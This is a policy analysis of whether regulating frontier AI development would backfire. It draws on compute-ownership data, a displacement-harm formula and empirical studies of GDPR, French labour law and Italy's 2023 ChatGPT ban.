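# Does unregulated AI development in large data centres make regulation counterproductive? The case for and against

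## The claim, and how to test it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and run them in very large data centres. Few laws cover this work, and those are recent. People who study AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how AI develops, disagree about whether more regulation would help. Some think it would be counterproductive, increasing the harm it targets, because rules would slow careful developers, help their rivals or become outdated almost at once. Others think AI is unusually easy to regulate because the work needs scarce, expensive chips, housed in data centres that satellites can photograph.

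### What happens in a large AI data centre

Epoch AI, a research organisation, is the main public source of estimates on AI data centres. It defines an AI data centre as a building, or a group of buildings near each other, running hardware that is specialised for AI and has a common owner or operator. That hardware consists mainly of AI chips, which are processors made for the many simple calculations that AI models need. Nvidia sells the best-known AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. The computing power that chips supply is usually called "compute".

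A training run uses compute to build a model, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out more or less random. The chips process a stretch of text, predict the next word, compare the prediction with the real word and calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. They then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A run repeats this over trillions of words, for weeks or months, and later stages reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. Thousands of chips have to share their adjustments constantly, which is one reason companies put so many of them in one place.

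The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it used, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In December 2026, the largest estimate for any model in Our World in Data was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models, so the real record may be higher.

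Inference is running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to produce answers or actions. Answering a single question takes very little computing power, but serving a billion users takes a great deal, and so does running agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own.

Research experiments take up the rest. Before a company commits to a large training run, it tries out ideas in many smaller ones, generates artificial text to train on and does basic research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and a combination of research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Within the second half, the final runs that produce a released model are probably the smaller part. Epoch AI found this pattern at OpenAI in 2024 and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed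 their spending when they prepared to list on the stock market. Three companies are a small sample, though they differ a good deal in size and business. A regulator is most likely to ask about the final training run, and a few existing laws attach duties to it. If the pattern is general, that run accounts for a modest share of the data centre's work.

### Who owns the compute, and how fast it grows

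Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of low-precision operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because peak figures overstate some chips' actual performance more than others'.

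Measured this way, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading US owners, and their share has fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch AI doubts that it amounts to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

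The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, and they rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory in between. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated, more tentatively, that these five together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to systems that choose posts and advertisements, and to other kinds of model. AI compute is therefore a good deal more spread out than frontier development.

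All these quantities are growing quickly. The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Juniewicz and You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. That is slower than in 2023, when the rate was roughly sixfold. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have published its own power capacity over several years, went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that this gave OpenAI about 17 times as much compute.

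Individual sites have grown too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was third at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order at the top is uncertain.

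Power is also only a proxy for compute, as a comparison between the United States and China shows. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and inferred the buildings' power from how much heat the units could remove. They then estimated which Huawei chips would have been available to fill the buildings, and arrived at a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the world's largest site by compute, has about 14 times as much.

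Electricity explains only part of that difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the operating buildings' power at 170 megawatts, or 18% of Colossus 2's, yet they supply only 7% of its compute. Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied chip performance by chip numbers in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and concluded that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are a large part of the reason. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 already has.

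### Two conclusions from the same facts

In roughly its strongest form, the claim that regulation would backfire is that a rule binds only the developers that a government can reach and that intend to comply, and these are likely to be the more careful ones. They lose time, compute or staff because of the rule, while other developers don't. Meanwhile, developers everywhere keep getting more chips and building more capable systems. The rule therefore shifts the lead towards developers who are less careful or harder to watch, which matters because the most advanced systems pose the gravest dangers, whoever builds them. Much the same systems then arrive, perhaps a few months later, under the control of these developers. Someone who argues this way can accept that unregulated development is dangerous but believe that regulation would make AI development more dangerous still.

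There are several routes by which this could happen, and they do not stand or fall together:

- A rule could cost innovation. Compliance takes money and skilled people, and some of what goes undone may be work that would have made AI safer.
- It could entrench the largest firms. A fixed cost that Google barely notices may be enough to stop a start-up, and a market with fewer competitors may be less careful or harder to govern.
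- It could cause displacement, which is the reappearance, among developers or in places the rule does not cover, of activity the rule reduced.
- A pause in training could store up compute. If chip factories carry on while training stops, developers restart with more chips than they had before.
- A compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, could go out of date. Algorithmic efficiency improves, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, and a fixed number gradually stops picking out the dangerous models.
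- A rule about releasing models could push work out of sight. A developer might keep its best model for internal use, inside the company, where outsiders learn little about it.

There is good evidence that capabilities spread quickly from the leading developers to everyone else. In a review of its findings from 2025, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, "complicating regulatory options". The gap was shorter for hacking ability in October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the closed models. A rule that covers only the frontier therefore protects against any given capability for only months. That brief protection is still a benefit, and the speed of diffusion does not show that regulation's harm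 outweighs it.

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. If five companies own over 70% of the compute, a regulator has few companies to oversee. The five developers that use the most compute are all American or belong to American companies, so the US government could write a common rule for most of the frontier, meaning one that binds every competing developer at once. Such a rule would weaken the argument that regulation hands the lead to a less careful rival, at least among those five. The data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images, building permits and other public records to cover 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A state that can demand documents and send inspectors ought to be able to find out more.

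A US rule that drove out a tenth of those five companies' compute would displace about 7% of the world's total, which is more than all the AI compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. China could not quickly absorb that much activity with the chips it has. This doesn't prove that displacement would be small, because US companies could ship their own chips to a third country. A Chinese developer would also gain ground on an American one slowed by the rule, even without adding any chips.

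A satellite image can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it can use, but not whether the computers inside are training a model or answering users' queries. One site can also run many unrelated jobs for different customers. Sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and their combined capacity is significant. Concentration therefore makes the second conclusion plausible for rules about who has large amounts of compute, but less plausible for rules about how they use it.

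### Counterproductive or too costly

Critics of regulation often confuse two complaints that require different evidence. A rule is counterproductive if it leaves the harm it targets greater than before, and too burdensome if it reduces that harm but destroys more value than the reduction is worth. A licensing scheme that cut AI-assisted fraud by a tenth but delayed a useful medicine by five years might well be too burdensome, but it wouldn't be counterproductive, because it would still have reduced fraud. A burdensome rule may only need to be narrower or cheaper to comply with, whereas tightening a counterproductive rule can make the harm worse.

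Comparing harm before and after a law can mislead when the activity it regulates grows 2.5-fold a year. Harm from AI could rise after almost any law simply because there is more AI. The fair comparison is with the harm that would have occurred on the same date without the law.

That comparison leads to a fairly exact test of whether a rule backfires, using this report's own arithmetic. Let Q be the amount of activity the rule covers, in whatever unit suits the case, and h the harm each unit does without the rule. The rule reduces covered activity by D and lowers the harm from each remaining unit to h'. A share L of the lost activity reappears outside the rule, where each unit does harm u.

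Without the rule, total harm is h × Q. With it, total harm is h' × (Q − D) from the activity that stays, plus u × L × D from the activity that reappears. Total harm rises only if

L × u × D > h × D + (h − h') × (Q − D)

The right side contains the rule's two benefits. The rule removes the harm of the activity that stops, h × D, and makes the remaining activity safer, which saves (h − h') on each of the Q − D units. The left side is the harm that comes back through displacement.

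Take Q = 100, D = 10 and h = 1, and suppose the rule makes covered activity a fifth safer, so that h' = 0.8. The right-hand side is 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28. Dividing by the 10 displaced units, harm rises only when L × u exceeds 2.8. Even if every displaced unit reappeared, each would have to do nearly three times as much harm as it did at home, and if only half reappeared, 5.6 times. Now suppose the rule is mostly paperwork and h' is 0.98. The right-hand side falls to 11.8, and harm rises once L × u exceeds 1.18. Full displacement to somewhere slightly worse would do it. A rule that drives out half of the covered activity has still less room for error:

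| Activity the rule drives out (D, of 100) | Bar for L × u if covered work becomes 20% safer | Bar for L × u if it becomes 2% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

A rule is therefore most likely to backfire if it displaces a lot of AI development and does little to make the remaining development safer. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the effects of any real law, but the general result does not depend on them.

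The bar never drops below 1 in these examples because displacement can raise total harm only if the displaced work is more dangerous in its new setting than it was at home with *no rule at all*. This holds as long as the rule does not make the covered work more harmful and no more activity reappears than the rule removed. Much AI development is already unregulated, so moving it to another unregulated place changes little in itself. A critic has to show that the new place is worse in some other way, for example because the developers there are more reckless, more secretive, or answerable to a hostile government.

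Other routes work through different terms. Innovation lost to compliance mostly makes a rule too burdensome, unless the loss falls on safety work, which raises h'. Entrenchment could also raise h' if firms with fewer competitors grow careless. When h' exceeds h, the rule can backfire without any displacement. For example, if 90 units remain at 1.12 each, total harm rises from 100 to 100.8. Work that moves from public release to internal use is also displaced, even though it stays in the same building, and u is then the harm it can do unobserved. Storing up compute displaces activity to a later date, and L might then exceed 1 because more activity could return than left. An outdated threshold usually makes a rule useless rather than counterproductive, though a developer that reshapes its work to stay under the threshold adds to L.

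The test adds up harm unit by unit. That is reasonable for fraud, faulty medical advice or ordinary cyberattacks, where twice the activity does about twice the damage, but it fits catastrophic risk badly. For example, a developer might train a system capable of helping to start a pandemic and lose control of who uses it. That risk depends mainly on the least careful developer able to build such a system, so making ninety units of other developers' work safer may hardly reduce it. If ten displaced units all went to one reckless laboratory near the frontier, the added risk could outweigh everything the rule achieved. If they were scattered over a hundred clusters too small to train such a system, they might add almost nothing to the catastrophic risk, even if each unit did more everyday harm than before. For risks of this kind, the average values of L and u matter much less than which developers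 gain from the rule and how close to the frontier they already are.

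## What regulation has done to innovation

The most familiar objection to AI rules is that they slow innovation. Economists have measured this effect for several other kinds of rule, and a few have looked at AI. Slower innovation can be reason enough to reject a rule, but it doesn't usually make the rule counterproductive. The size of the slowdown still matters, because a rule that took up a third of a careful developer's research effort could change which company leads, while one that took up a hundredth probably wouldn't.

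Nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented, so researchers count things that tend to accompany invention, such as patents, new apps or investments in start-ups. They also have to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a similar unregulated group from the change in the regulated group over the same period. If investment fell by 10% in Europe and rose by 5% in the United States, researchers using this method would attribute the whole 15-point gap to the European rule. This is valid only if investment would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both places.

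### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has fifty employees. The firm must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study how a regulatory burden affects invention. They followed 182,347 French firms that had between 10 and 100 employees at the start, from 1994 to 2007, and matched them to patent records.

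The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, but it dips just below fifty employees. New inventions make firms grow, and a firm with 49 employees has a reason not to grow. The dip could have some other cause, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test on about 20,000 manufacturers that export. When foreign demand for a firm's products rises for reasons outside its control, the firm usually invents more, with a 10% larger market bringing about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded far less than others to such increases in demand.

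To estimate the national effect from these patterns, Aghion and colleagues built a model of how firms grow and compete. In the model, the regulation works like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduces total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms inventing less, and a small part from firms being fewer or smaller. The 5.7% figure depends on the model, unlike the dip and the weak response to demand, which were observed directly.

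Only incremental patents declined, not radical ones, which Aghion and colleagues identified by later citations or by the novelty of the patent's text. Their explanation is that a firm willing to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to let it grow well past fifty employees. Results differ in other research on labour law, some of which they cite. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found that stronger employment protection in US states increased innovation, possibly because employers could no longer use the threat of dismissal to capture the gains from their employees' ideas. Griffith and Macartney compared multinationals' subsidiaries in different countries and found that employment protection reduced radical but not incremental innovation, the reverse of the French result.

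The study leaves out the largest French firms, and a works council has little in common with a safety test. The part most likely to apply to AI is the incentive near a threshold. A developer just below the size at which duties begin has a reason to stay there. A developer far above it has less reason to hold back its next model, especially if the duty costs about the same however much the developer grows, because holding back would save it almost nothing. The French burden keeps rising with payroll, so it also discourages firms already above the threshold. A law that requires one safety framework and a set of reports from each frontier developer discourages those above its threshold much less.

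### Europe's privacy law

The closest large precedent for an AI law is probably the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that also regulates a fast-moving digital industry broadly. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to seek informed consent for collecting personal data, to let people see, correct and erase their data, and to report breaches promptly. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

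*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of how much the GDPR reduced innovation. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so users would apparently have wanted some of the missing apps. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from the store.

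The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by GDPR. The law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such apps hard to find. They therefore infer GDPR's effect from the timing of changes in the store, but Google was removing many apps at about the same time. In a reply to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support recent versions of Android, then removed many that didn't. It was the first removal on that scale in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before GDPR took effect, and about half a million more by the end of April 2018.

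Apple's store is a useful comparison because GDPR applied there too but Apple had no sudden purge. Its number of apps barely changed in the second quarter of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016. This comparison is also imperfect, because Apple charges developers $99 a year and Google charges $25 once. Google's store had therefore probably accumulated more apps that earned almost nothing, and a new compliance cost would drive those out first.

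Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, whose answers don't depend on Google's purge. One in seven said they had removed an app because of GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR therefore did lead to the removal of some apps, but the survey doesn't measure how many, so the third that disappeared is best treated as an upper limit on GDPR's effect. The purge of old apps is a less likely explanation for the fall in new ones, but Google also tightened its review of new apps and changed its search rankings around that time, which could have reduced both launches and installations.

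Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment deals in the EU and the United States and found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU after GDPR took effect. That version covered only about four months of enforcement. The published version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger gap of 26.1%, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Relative to the US, deals fell by about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data and about 30% for ventures up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months, and part of it persisted through the next six.

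These figures describe the gap between Europe and the United States, which can be wider than Europe's loss. If each region starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe has 90 and the United States 110. Europe is then 18% behind, though it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. Jia and colleagues found a similar decline when they compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so a shift of deals to the United States is unlikely to explain the whole result.

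A boom in American venture capital would also widen the gap, with or without GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, since a general boom should lift both. In the data-reliant European industries, funding rounds with US investors but none from the EU fell by a relative 19.2%. US investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone. Such investors often supply advice and judgment as well as money, so Europe may have lost some of that too. The evidence that GDPR reduced early investment in European data companies is fairly strong, at least for the first year.

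The effect on ordinary firms looks much smaller. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms. Two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms and did 15% less computation. GDPR regulates personal data, not computation, but a firm with less data has less to process. The paper estimates that the elasticity of substitution between data and computation is between 0.32 and 0.44, which means that if data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computation, firms use only about 3 to 4% less data for each unit of computation.

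Firms behaved as though the law had made data 22% more expensive. Data made up 23% of their spending on storing and processing information, so the overall cost of information rose by 3.9%. Information is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by less: 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, or about €18 billion a year across the EU industries in the study. These estimates cover only day-to-day costs and exclude lost innovation, the benefits of privacy and all multinational firms.

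The small final figure would not apply to a frontier developer, because computing is one of its main expenses. If a rule raised the cost of computing and data by 3.9%, most of that increase would be reflected in the developer's total costs. The finding that data and computation are used together might still apply, so a law that restricted training data could reduce the use of AI chips even if it did not mention them.

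### A month without ChatGPT

A case in Italy came close to an experiment on regulating AI itself. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority unexpectedly ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training.

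The best-known finding about Italy's ChatGPT ban, that it halved programmers' output for two days, is not well supported. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The 50% fall was in the chance that a programmer published a release, meaning a finished version of software. Releases are rare, and were recorded on only about 2.4% of user-days in the relevant sample. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and wider measures of their activity showed no significant change.

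A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and separated experienced programmers from less experienced ones. Less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

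Their explanation is that ChatGPT made many mistakes and that beginners were bad at catching them. They cite an analysis by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. That describes the ChatGPT of 2023. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and nobody should expect a ban today to make beginners more productive. The study also covered only four working days on either side of the ban. Programmers could get round the ban, too. Interest in tools that hide a user's location rose quickly, and GitHub's coding assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available.

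The effect on share prices seems worse. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or improve, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones, and small and new companies suffered most.

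A 9% fall is too large to reflect only the loss of ChatGPT for a month. For a company worth fifteen times its annual profit, it equals about sixteen months' profit. Investors may have feared further restrictions, which would fit the finding that exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after the service returned. Other news may also have moved the prices. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, and suggest large listed companies may have gained a little from the trouble the ban caused smaller rivals. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

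Italy's order withdrew a finished product from users in one country. OpenAI could keep training models in its American data centres while the order was in force. The episode therefore provides evidence about what people lose when a regulator cuts off a tool they already use, but little about how a safety rule would affect the company that makes it.

### Managers' plans and new laws

A survey experiment comes closer to measuring how AI regulation affects decisions. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than a thousand US managers to read about different proposed AI regulations, so differences between the groups should come from what they read. Managers who read about regulation rated safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They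 also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training employees and buying AI software.

These are intentions that the managers did not have to act on. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), also asked managers to make choices about budgets and hiring, but those choices were hypothetical too. And the managers run businesses that might use AI, so their answers are weak evidence about the companies that build it. The experiment does show that the prospect of a rule can change plans before the rule exists.

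Slower adoption of a technology can do serious harm. Jia and colleagues describe work by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals adopted electronic medical records significantly less in US states that restricted hospitals' release of patient information. Miller and Tucker also estimated that a 10% increase in the use of such records could prevent 16 infant deaths per 100,000 births. If both findings are right, laws meant to protect patients' privacy led to some infant deaths. The laws may still have protected privacy, so they are a clear example of rules that do too much harm without being counterproductive.

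Laws aimed at frontier developers are too new to provide much evidence of their effect on investment or releases. The EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. The published study of GDPR and venture capital used almost a year of data from after enforcement began, and most of its sample came from before. The effect on AI investment will be harder to measure because AI investment has been growing so fast that it could keep rising even if the laws deterred a large amount of it.

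### Rules that encourage innovation

Regulation may also increase innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued this in 1995 about environmental rules, and economists call it the Porter hypothesis. They argued that companies overlook profitable improvements, and that a well-designed rule forces them to look for these. For example, a factory that must cut its solvent waste might redesign its process so that it also buys less solvent. Porter and van der Linde called such savings "innovation offsets", and thought they could partly cover the cost of compliance, or sometimes exceed it.

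The evidence mostly supports a modest version of the hypothesis, despite the obvious objection that companies already want to make money and shouldn't need a regulator to show them how. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), cited by Jia and colleagues, found little evidence that an industry's compliance costs were related to how many patents it applied for. That counts against both the claim that rules stimulate invention in general and the claim that they suppress it. A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead companies to invent cleaner technologies.

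In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) applies this argument to AI as part of a wider case against deregulating to win an international race. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty while unclear liability paralyses companies, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards "did not kill the auto industry" but created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

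AI regulation may produce fewer innovation offsets than car emission standards do. Emission standards create demand for cleaner cars, and under some schemes a company that builds them can also sell credits to other carmakers. Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to publish plans, test their models and report incidents, none of which gives customers a new product to buy. Some offsets are still possible. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour may also catch ordinary failures that annoy customers, and better security against theft protects the developer's investment as well as the public. A requirement for outside testing would create a market for better tests. But while regulators can measure a car's emissions, they have no comparable measure of how likely an AI system is to help cause a catastrophe. This makes it much harder to set a target and let developers find the cheapest way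 to reach it, which is the kind of rule that Porter and van der Linde favoured.

Both venture-capital studies of GDPR found money moving away from regulated markets, which is evidence against the claim that investment flows towards them. The claim about uncertainty has more support. According to INFORMS, uncertainty about compliance may have been one reason for the fall in deals, because GDPR's requirements are partly open to interpretation and national authorities might enforce them differently. Demirer and colleagues likewise note that the law requires firms to take measures appropriate to the risk without specifying which ones. Some of the effects these studies measured may therefore be due to vagueness, which clearer drafting could reduce. But investors in 2018 had to respond to the law as it was, and a new AI law is likely to be vague in places too.

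The EU has since run into this problem with its AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, and these duties were due to start in August 2026. Companies were meant to be able to show compliance by following European technical standards, but the standards were late, and some member states had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies would otherwise face extra cost and uncertainty. The resulting amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the start to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

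The high-risk duties had never applied, so their postponement can't be direct evidence that the Act was damaging innovation, though some people take it as an admission of that. It does support Abiri's point about clarity, since a company can't plan for a test that nobody has written. The delay also meant that companies that prepared early paid for work they didn't yet need, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves.

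### From app makers to frontier developers

Most of the harm in these studies fell on small or young firms, which are least able to absorb the fixed costs of compliance. Demirer and colleagues found that GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger firms. Results from app makers and three-year-old start-ups therefore probably overstate the burden on frontier developers.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two cases are. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of complying with GDPR between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Suppose that a frontier AI law cost a developer the full $70 million every year. This is only a stand-in. A law that required a few published documents would cost far less, while one that required months of outside testing for every model could cost more. The burden depends mainly on the size of the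 developer:

| Developer's annual revenue | $70 million as a share of revenue | Equivalent in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 14% | 51 |
| $5 billion | 1.4% | 5 |
| $20 billion | 0.35% | 1.3 |
| $50 billion | 0.14% | 0.5 |

The largest frontier developers have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, so they belong in the bottom two rows. If such a company spent $1 billion on a single training run, the $70 million compliance bill would add 7% to the cost, which is unlikely to make it drop the project. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the same bill could be enough to stop the project.

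Delay could cost a large developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion by a quarter, or $5 billion. Each day of delay would cost it about $14 million in sales. Five days would cost as much as the year's compliance bill, and three months would cost about $1.25 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because the company would recover some of those sales later and save the cost of serving customers in the meantime. Even so, waiting for permission is a very different burden from filing reports while work continues. None of the GDPR studies measured the effect of a rule that makes companies wait for permission, because GDPR does not require a licence to collect data.

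GDPR restricts the use of personal information, the main input for many of the apps and ventures in these studies. Some made their money by selling advertisements based on it, and Janßen and colleagues found that 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising had lost revenue. A safety test doesn't restrict a frontier developer's main input in the same way. Limits on training data or compute would, so the GDPR results are a better guide to those limits than to safety tests.

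Rules on high-risk uses of AI affect thousands of ordinary companies, many of them small, that buy a model from someone else and build a product around it. These companies resemble the firms in the GDPR studies much more closely than OpenAI or Google does. Such rules could plausibly reduce investment in new European AI products by a fifth or more while hardly affecting the pace of research in the largest data centres. For someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk, that would be a large loss of investment with very little benefit.

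For the largest developers, staff time may also be a better measure of regulation's burden than money. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a developer can't quickly hire more of them. A law that made these people spend their time on forms could make the developer's other work less safe while adding little to its expenses. A law that required better testing could equally lead the developer to train more testers. In the experiment by Cuéllar and colleagues, managers who read about regulation planned to move money towards AI strategy and ethics. This is mildly encouraging, though they were planning how to use AI, not how to test frontier models.

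## Whether rules favour the largest developers

Some argue that regulation also entrenches the biggest AI companies by changing which companies are left to compete. On this argument, the fixed cost of compliance weighs most on small firms, as the $70 million example showed, so some never enter the market and others sell themselves to a larger company that already has compliance staff. The remaining companies, including the owners of the largest data centres, can then charge more. They also have more money and better access when governments write the next rule.

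Rules burden smaller developers more, mostly because the same compliance cost is a larger share of a smaller budget. It is less certain that AI rules keep out firms that would otherwise have entered the market, or that the largest companies then use their influence to shape later rules in their favour. Entrenchment makes a rule counterproductive only if the remaining companies become less careful or weaken the rules that bind them.

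### Websites and their suppliers

The best measurement of this effect comes from a study of GDPR. Websites hire outside suppliers to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each supplier directly, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France.

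One week after enforcement of GDPR began, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15%. Three quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline, so the law was very probably the cause. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, mainly those owned by Google and Facebook, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

| Change from before GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
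|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | about zero |
| Concentration, all suppliers | +17% | about zero |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but this doesn't prove it was temporary. Sites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, and ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting loss. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so site owners may have concluded they could safely go back to their old suppliers. Concentration lasted longest in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, which suggests that better enforcement might have made the effect last longer. Johnson and colleagues could not observe prices, so they don't know whether Google or Facebook gained any power to charge more.

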